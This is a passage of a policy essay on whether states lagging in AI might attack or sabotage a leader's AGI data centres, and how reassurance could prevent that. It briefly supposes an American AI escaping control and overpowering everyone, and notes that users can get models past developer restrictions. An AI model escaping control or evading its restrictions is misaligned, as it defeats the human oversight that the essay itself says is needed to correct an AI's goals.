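The shift in power matters most. Burdette and Demelash think an attack is most likely if leaders expect AGI to bring explosive growth and decisive military advantages, especially if they also expect the change to be rapid and the first country's lead to last. A trailing state has less reason to attack if AI spreads slowly through factories and armies, because it can hope to catch up, or if the lead will be brief, because it can wait.

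An attack also has to be an efficient way to stop the state's decline. A few vulnerable data centres would be a tempting target, so Burdette and Demelash suggest that the leader build dispersed, hardened and redundant ones if AGI turns out to need huge amounts of compute. The attacker must also expect to avoid a general war, which could bring about the fate it was trying to escape.

Finally, the state that is behind has to see the leader as hostile. For Burdette and Demelash, this includes fearing that a stronger rival will make excessive demands, as well as fearing war. Britain and France have nuclear weapons and are far behind the United States in AI, but they are unlikely to bomb a data centre in Memphis because they don't expect the United States to use AI to destroy them.

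A government would need to be fairly confident on all four points. If they were independent and each had an even chance of being met, the chance of all four being met would be about 6 per cent. They are probably not independent, since a government that sees its rival as a deadly enemy will also tend to expect the worst of its technology. Even so, Burdette and Demelash conclude that the probability of war is low in absolute terms.

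*Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI* works through three scenarios and concludes that a state is more likely to attack to preserve a monopoly on AGI than to prevent one. An earlier version of the paper reached the same conclusion. One likely reason is that a state with AGI knows that it works and may have new weapons that let it attack with fewer losses, whereas a trailing state has to act on a forecast. An attack by the leader may therefore be the greater danger. But a trailing state that expects such an attack has another reason to strike before the leader is ready.

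The United States also worries about losing its lead. *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), by Jacob Stokes of the Center for a New American Security, recommends an exercise in which American officials would work out when and how to act against a Chinese AGI project. Stokes is the former Obama administration official whose discussion of strikes on Chinese data centres drew attention in September. Wilkins (2026), in *Former Obama Admin Official Says It's Time To Consider Military Strikes*, describes Stokes's report as a call to begin preparing drills.

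Stokes himself doubts that AGI would automatically bring geopolitical dominance. A state would first have to turn AGI into useful products, weapons and influence at a reasonable cost, and it might fail. If he is right, the shift in power might be too small or too slow to justify a war. An exercise could still be worthwhile because it might persuade officials that strikes would not work.

### How much depends on belief

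Suppose that the leaders of a trailing state regard losing the race and nuclear war as equally bad. An attack then pays only if:

(chance that the leader will disarm them) × (chance that the attack prevents it) > added risk of nuclear war

The left side is the amount by which the attack reduces their chance of being disarmed. The numbers below are purely illustrative.

| Chance that the leader will disarm them | Chance that the attack prevents it | Reduction in the chance of being disarmed | Added risk of nuclear war | Does it pay? |
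|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 20% | 6 points | 10 points | No |
| 90% | 20% | 18 points | 10 points | Yes |
| 90% | 10% | 9 points | 10 points | No |
| 90% | 20% | 18 points | 25 points | No |
| 30% | 5%, by quiet sabotage | 1.5 points | 1 point | Yes |

The top two rows have the same weapons, targets and dangers, and differ only in what the leaders believe about their rival. Attacking becomes the better choice once they put the chance of being disarmed above 50 per cent. Two governments with the same intelligence reports could easily disagree about whether the chance is that high.

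Assuming that the two disasters are equally bad makes an attack look more worthwhile. If nuclear war would be twice as bad as losing the race, the attack in the top row would not be worthwhile even if the lagging state's leaders were certain that their rival would disarm them. Most citizens would probably rather be subjugated than go through a nuclear war. But a dictator who expects to lose power, and perhaps his life, in either case may be more willing to risk war.

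A 20 per cent chance of success may also be too high. An attack that delays the leader by one to five years prevents defeat only if the trailing state uses that time to catch up, protect its nuclear forces or negotiate a lasting agreement.

As the bottom row shows, a government might sabotage a project it would never bomb. A quiet attack is unlikely to work, but it can still be worth trying if it carries very little risk.

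Clark points out that people who advise governments may make an attack more likely if they convince leaders that AI will transform the balance of power, but will leave leaders unprepared if they keep quiet.

### The chain of premises about China

In the IAPS analysis, Oscar Delaney estimated a 25 per cent chance that MAIM describes what will happen. He combined three premises: that China would fear losing its power (70 per cent), that it would then seriously delay American AI (60 per cent), and that the United States would back down (60 per cent). There are serious arguments for and against each premise.

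China's best reason to fear an American superintelligence is that automated AI research could turn a small American lead into a large one. China would be no safer if the American system escaped control and overpowered everyone. The strongest argument against this fear is that China's nuclear weapons would probably still protect it.

Delaney thinks that if the United States pulled ahead over a period of months to years, China would have both a reason to worry and time to respond. If progress is faster, China may not notice in time, and if it is slower, the United States may never get far enough ahead. But he also notes that influential people in China are more likely than their American counterparts to doubt that language models will lead to superintelligence, so China could misunderstand American progress even while watching it closely.

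The main reason to expect a frightened China to attack is that it would not trust the United States to leave its government alone, given America's history of overthrowing governments it opposed. But China would also fear escalation, and it might expect to keep up by stealing American models, though with much less compute it could run fewer copies of them.

China's leaders would also have to consider how much the United States would lose even if it won. Delaney distinguishes a decisive advantage from an overwhelming one, which would let its holder win while losing almost nothing. If attacking China could still lead to the destruction of a few American cities, or divert resources from an economic boom, the United States might prefer to leave China alone. A Chinese leader who believed this would have much less reason to attack.

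The United States might back down after such an attack because American voters care more about avoiding nuclear war than about dominating the world, and China would probably offer to limit its own AI in return. The president could also say that the country was slowing down for safety reasons, an explanation that OpenAI's pause in September 2026 has made more believable. The best argument against expecting the United States to back down is that American developers might carry on in underground or scattered data centres while hawkish politicians demanded revenge.

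Delaney multiplies the three figures as if they were largely independent, although he recognises that China is less likely to attack if it expects a violent response. This could change the result considerably. Suppose that China can partly predict the American reaction. It attacks in 80 per cent of the cases where the United States would back down and in 30 per cent of the cases where it would not. The overall chance that a frightened China attacks is still 60 per cent:

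0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.60

But the United States now backs down in 80 per cent of the cases where China attacks. The chance that MAIM works rises from 25 to 34 per cent, and the chance that China attacks and the United States refuses to back down falls from 17 to 8 per cent. If China misjudged American politics, both chances would move the other way, so good diplomatic reporting could matter as much as good missiles.

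### Doubts about a preventive war

Rendall and colleagues accept that states have fought preventive wars when they feared a rival would gain a decisive advantage, but they give reasons to doubt that AI would lead to one. Superintelligence is still theoretical, and policymakers with no experience of it may dismiss it as science fiction. Cyberattacks might not be enough to stop a project, and it is hard to imagine China or the United States going to war with a nuclear-armed rival over an activity that looks harmless.

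These are good reasons to expect peace while superintelligence remains speculative, but the protection that comes from disbelief would disappear if an intelligence explosion became obvious. Rendall and colleagues think an attack would be most tempting at that point. Leaders who had dismissed the danger for years might then have to decide within weeks whether to attack, with no plans and no understandings with their rivals.

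Their main historical reason for concern is the Cuban missile crisis, when the United States risked nuclear war rather than accept a change it found threatening. The parallel is useful but imperfect, because Kennedy chose a blockade over an air strike and everyone agreed that the missiles were weapons. A government would find it harder to persuade its own generals, let alone its allies, to risk nuclear war over a data centre.

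Rendall and colleagues also fear miscalculation. AI is harder to count than planes or missiles, so each side might think it is stronger. A country could enter a confrontation without knowing that its rival's hackers had already compromised its systems. Both governments might then expect to win, or at least expect the other to back down.

### China: close behind, with its own projects to lose

There is little public sign that China's strategists think AGI might justify a war. CNAS finds that AGI is becoming a higher priority for Beijing, but that it is not, and may never be, the "North Star" for China's AI community that it is in Silicon Valley.

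Chinese reactions to Stokes's report support the same conclusion. Peng Jiahao, a researcher at the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Research Institute, told the broadcaster 看看新闻 that nuclear weapons and AGI are completely different. He expects AGI to underlie almost all future technology and compares it to the internet, which nobody calls a weapon. He saw the proposal as evidence that the United States was becoming impatient. An article on the news site 观察者网 objected to using a technology that did not yet exist as a reason to attack civilian infrastructure.

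A commentary on the news site 华侨网 conceded that a think tank's report is not American policy but argued that discussing such strikes openly would poison the atmosphere. It said China opposes the weaponisation of technology and wants to keep military AI under human control. It quoted an American critic, William Hartung, who called it reckless to bomb data centres over how China might use them in future.

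These public responses to an American threat reveal little about secret military planning. Some older evidence suggests that China's armed forces might be quicker to worry. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) cites research showing that Chinese military analysts consistently treated the success of AlphaGo, the Google DeepMind program that mastered the board game Go, as part of American state power. They might interpret a breakthrough at OpenAI the same way, even if the American government had no part in it.

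If China decided to attack, distance would be a serious problem. Memphis is about 10,000 kilometres from the nearest part of China. China has few if any conventional missiles that can fly that far, and its intercontinental missiles normally carry nuclear warheads. American officers tracking one on radar could not reliably tell whether it carried ordinary explosives. China has promised since 1964 never to use nuclear weapons first, but the officers might not trust that promise with a missile approaching.

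Sabotage would be easier than an armed attack. In February 2024 American agencies warned that Chinese state hackers had broken into the networks of power, water and transport companies, apparently to prepare for disruption in a crisis. Hackers could use the same access to disrupt a data centre's electricity supply, although many sites have generators and some have their own power plants.

China could also attack chip production in Taiwan, which is less than 200 kilometres from the Chinese coast, though this would hurt its own chip supply too. Rendall and colleagues worry that an AI race would make the dispute over Taiwan more likely to become a war. Delaney adds that if China and America were already fighting over the island, attacks on American data centres would seem much less outlandish.

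If China attacked the United States, it would risk its own AI projects, its foreign trade and the survival of the Communist Party. It also has better options than a trailing state with no AI industry, because it can keep trying to catch up and can offer to slow down if the United States does.

It can also make non-military threats. In October 2025 China announced sweeping controls on exports of rare earths, which manufacturers need for powerful magnets. Within weeks it suspended them as part of a truce in which the United States cut some tariffs and suspended a rule extending its own export restrictions to many more Chinese companies. A threat like this is easier to believe than a threat to bomb Memphis, and China can withdraw it if the other side agrees to a deal. An open attack on American soil would make sense for China only if such methods had failed and its leaders were convinced they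 were about to lose everything.

### Russia: a large arsenal and little frontier AI

Russian leaders took AI's strategic importance seriously before most governments did. In 2017 Vladimir Putin told students that whoever led in AI would become "the ruler of the world". He added that a monopoly would be undesirable and that Russia would share its knowledge if it took the lead. Russia is now in no position to lead, so by his reasoning another country's lead would endanger Russia.

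Russia's leaders would probably care more about whether their nuclear forces could still retaliate than about who had the most capable AI. Russia's nuclear doctrine allows nuclear use if an enemy disables critical sites in a way that would disrupt Russian retaliation. An AI-enabled attack on Russia's command network could meet that condition, whereas training a model in Tennessee would not. Russian leaders might still claim that the training was the first step towards such an attack.

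Russia could not easily escape the danger by stealing an American model, because it has so little compute that it could run relatively few copies. LawAI warns that countries expecting to lose their nuclear deterrent will turn to high-risk strategies to preserve it, and Russia has fewer safe strategies than China.

Russia has more ways to hit the United States. Its newest attack submarines carry long-range cruise missiles, which could reach data centres near the American coast without using nuclear weapons. Its roughly 1,800 deployed nuclear warheads could destroy every large data centre in the country, but using them would start a nuclear war.

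Russia also has almost no frontier AI for the United States to destroy in return, which could make the American response to a Russian attack harder to predict. If China bombed an American data centre, the United States could bomb a similar one in China and consider the matter settled. If Russia did so, the United States would have to choose a different kind of target, such as an airbase or a port, and Russian leaders might see that as an escalation.

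Some Russian strategists have argued for much more aggressive nuclear threats. In June 2023 Sergei Karaganov, a prominent foreign policy expert, wrote that Russia might have to strike several countries with nuclear weapons to break the West's will to support Ukraine. Alexei Arbatov and two other arms control specialists replied in the newspaper Kommersant that nuclear war was a bad way to solve problems. The dispute was about Ukraine, not AI, but it shows that Russian experts disagree about how far nuclear threats can go.

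Russia's threats over Ukraine probably helped keep NATO troops out of the war and delayed some weapons deliveries, but they did not make Western countries abandon Ukraine.

### Threatening to win a share

A nuclear state that cannot compete in AI might threaten the leader to gain a share of AI's benefits or some control over how the leader uses them. The threat could work even if the state could not stop the leader's AI project by force, provided the leader feared war enough to bargain.

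Suppose a threat has a 30 per cent chance of winning terms that would keep the trailing state safe, but adds 3 percentage points to the risk of nuclear war. If the state believes it otherwise has a 30 per cent chance of being disarmed, the threat reduces that chance by 9 points, so it is worth making. The missile attack in the table was not worthwhile under the same belief.

But the leading state can do the same calculation. If American officials know that Russian leaders see only a 30 per cent chance of being disarmed, they also know that Russia would be foolish to carry out its threat. The threat works only if American officials are unsure what Russia believes, or if they fear that a crisis could escalate by accident. Russia therefore has reason to exaggerate its fear, which would make a sincere warning harder to recognise.

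Russia's demands would also matter. A demand to control American AI companies would be hard to take seriously, but a demand for protection against being disarmed would be more believable, because a state facing the loss of its deterrent has more at stake than one seeking profits.

The commitment problem limits what such a bargain could offer. The leader could cut off access to its models overnight or break a promise to share future wealth. Chips on Russian soil would be more useful, but they would become obsolete within a few years and might contain a way to disable them remotely. Russia would probably do best to demand limits on missile interceptors and satellites, because it could see a violation while it still had time to respond.

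If Russia won a share of the benefits by threatening the leader, other nuclear states would have a reason to try the same. The leader might do better to offer every country some benefits before anyone made a threat, so that it didn't appear to be giving in to blackmail.

### A smaller nuclear state with limited reach

Pakistan, for example, has nuclear weapons but does not lead in AI, and its longest-range missile, which can fly about 2,750 kilometres, cannot reach the United States. Pakistan would worry mainly about India, which could use AI from an American company to find Pakistani missile launchers.

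India has large data centres within Pakistan's reach. In 2025 the Indian conglomerate Reliance announced that it was building gigawatt-scale sites at Jamnagar, about 400 kilometres from Karachi. But bombing them might achieve little, because the AI that India's armed forces use could be running in Virginia. Pakistan would also risk war with a much larger nuclear-armed country.

Threatening the supplier would be no easier, since Pakistan cannot hit the United States. Pakistan could ask Washington not to sell India the most dangerous military tools, or ask China, its main arms supplier, for similar ones. India and Pakistan could also add large data centres to the lists of nuclear installations they already promise not to attack. This would help prevent accidents in a crisis, but it would not address AI running in a third country.

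North Korea has only about 60 warheads but has tested missiles that can probably reach the American mainland. It has also used a nuclear crisis to gain benefits before. Under a 1994 deal, the United States and its partners promised it two nuclear power reactors and 500,000 tonnes of fuel oil a year in return for freezing its plutonium programme. They delivered much of the oil but never finished the reactors.

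Kim Jong Un might try something similar with AI, perhaps demanding computing power and a promise that nobody would use AI to overthrow him. An actual attack on an American data centre would be close to suicidal. The United States could easily meet a modest demand, but North Korea would have to worry that a foreign chip or model contained a hidden means of spying on its government.

### Reassuring a rival that fears being trampled

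Patell and Guest examine how the United States could make an attack less attractive to its rivals. They use "trampling" to mean using AI to threaten another country's survival. A rival may attack if it believes that trampling is coming, even if the United States is not capable of it.

They argue that rivals will probably be unsure whether AI can provide a decisive strategic advantage, whether the United States is on track to get one, and whether it would use that advantage against them. These doubts make reassurance easier than it first appears.

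If a rival puts each of these at 90 per cent, assuming the previous condition holds, it would put its overall chance of being trampled at 73 per cent. That is well above the 50 per cent at which attacking became the better choice in the earlier example. If American diplomacy reduces only the last figure to 60 per cent, the total falls to just under 49 per cent. Attacking is then no longer the better choice, even though the rival is still very suspicious of the United States.

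The reassurance may not have to last forever either. A rival that expects to catch up in five years needs to believe it will be safe until then.

Patell and Guest find it much harder to reassure a rival that has no such doubts. Besides the commitment problem, the people who made a promise might leave office or change their minds. They consider several ways to make the promise more believable:

- The United States could stake its reputation on a public promise. But a state that dominated the world might not need a good reputation, and American voters might not punish a president for breaking a promise to an adversary.
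- It could spend a great deal of money to show goodwill. A government that secretly planned to trample its rivals would gladly spend the same amount, because it has even more to gain from avoiding an early attack.
- It could place valuable assets in escrow and lose them if it broke its word. This gives it a material reason to behave, but the assets would have to be worth more than world domination.
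- It could build AI systems that cannot help with trampling, or that refuse to do so. If this worked and rivals could check it, they would not have to trust American politicians at all.

The last option is the strongest in principle. In one version, a developer would write respect for other countries' sovereignty into its model's specification, the document that sets out how the model should behave. But users can often get models to do things their developers have forbidden, and anyone with a copy of a model can cheaply retrain it. A rival would also need to know that the United States had no other powerful models hidden.

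Even a perfectly obedient model might invent a material or a sensor that American engineers could later use in a weapon. It might also help design a successor without the same restrictions. Developers could try to make the restrictions permanent across generations, but a model that nobody could correct would itself be dangerous, because people may need to change an AI's goals when something goes wrong.

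Patell and Guest therefore suggest combining many weaker measures, including regular diplomacy and changes to how the government controls its most powerful AI. They reject the objection that this would be a favour to America's enemies, because the United States would also suffer terribly in a preventive war. During the Cold War, the United States sometimes chose nuclear forces that made war less likely over forces that would have improved its chances of winning one.

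Their argument is most convincing for China, which has many reasons to keep trading with the United States and may doubt that superintelligence is near. Russia would be harder to reassure, because it has little prospect of catching up and would have to rely on the leader's restraint for longer. It might also suspect that any AI able to respect Russian sovereignty could learn to stop respecting it.

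### What would settle the question

Better evidence about what governments believe would help most to answer this question. Researchers could run war games with retired officials from China, Russia and the United States, and tell different teams that the chance of being disarmed was 10, 50 or 90 per cent. They could also vary the risk of nuclear war and how long an attack would be likely to delay the leader's AI development. If most teams refused to strike even at 90 per cent, that would support Burdette and Demelash's low estimate. If many chose to strike at 50 per cent, the danger would look much greater. However, players may be bolder than real leaders because they know that no one will die in a game.

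Military preparations would be more reliable evidence than speeches. China might develop conventional missiles that can reach the American interior, practise attacks on mock data centres, or send more of its missile submarines to sea as American AI improves. Russia might name foreign AI projects as a threat in its nuclear doctrine. Some of these steps would have other explanations, but several together would suggest that the trailing states had started to take the danger seriously.

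The American and Chinese governments could also ask each other directly which projects they would consider intolerable and how they would interpret an unexplained failure at one of their own data centres. According to CNAS, their leaders discussed AI in Beijing in May 2026 and told their representatives to set up a channel for further talks, which officials could use for this. Each government would have reasons to exaggerate, but the other could test its answers more easily before a crisis than during one.
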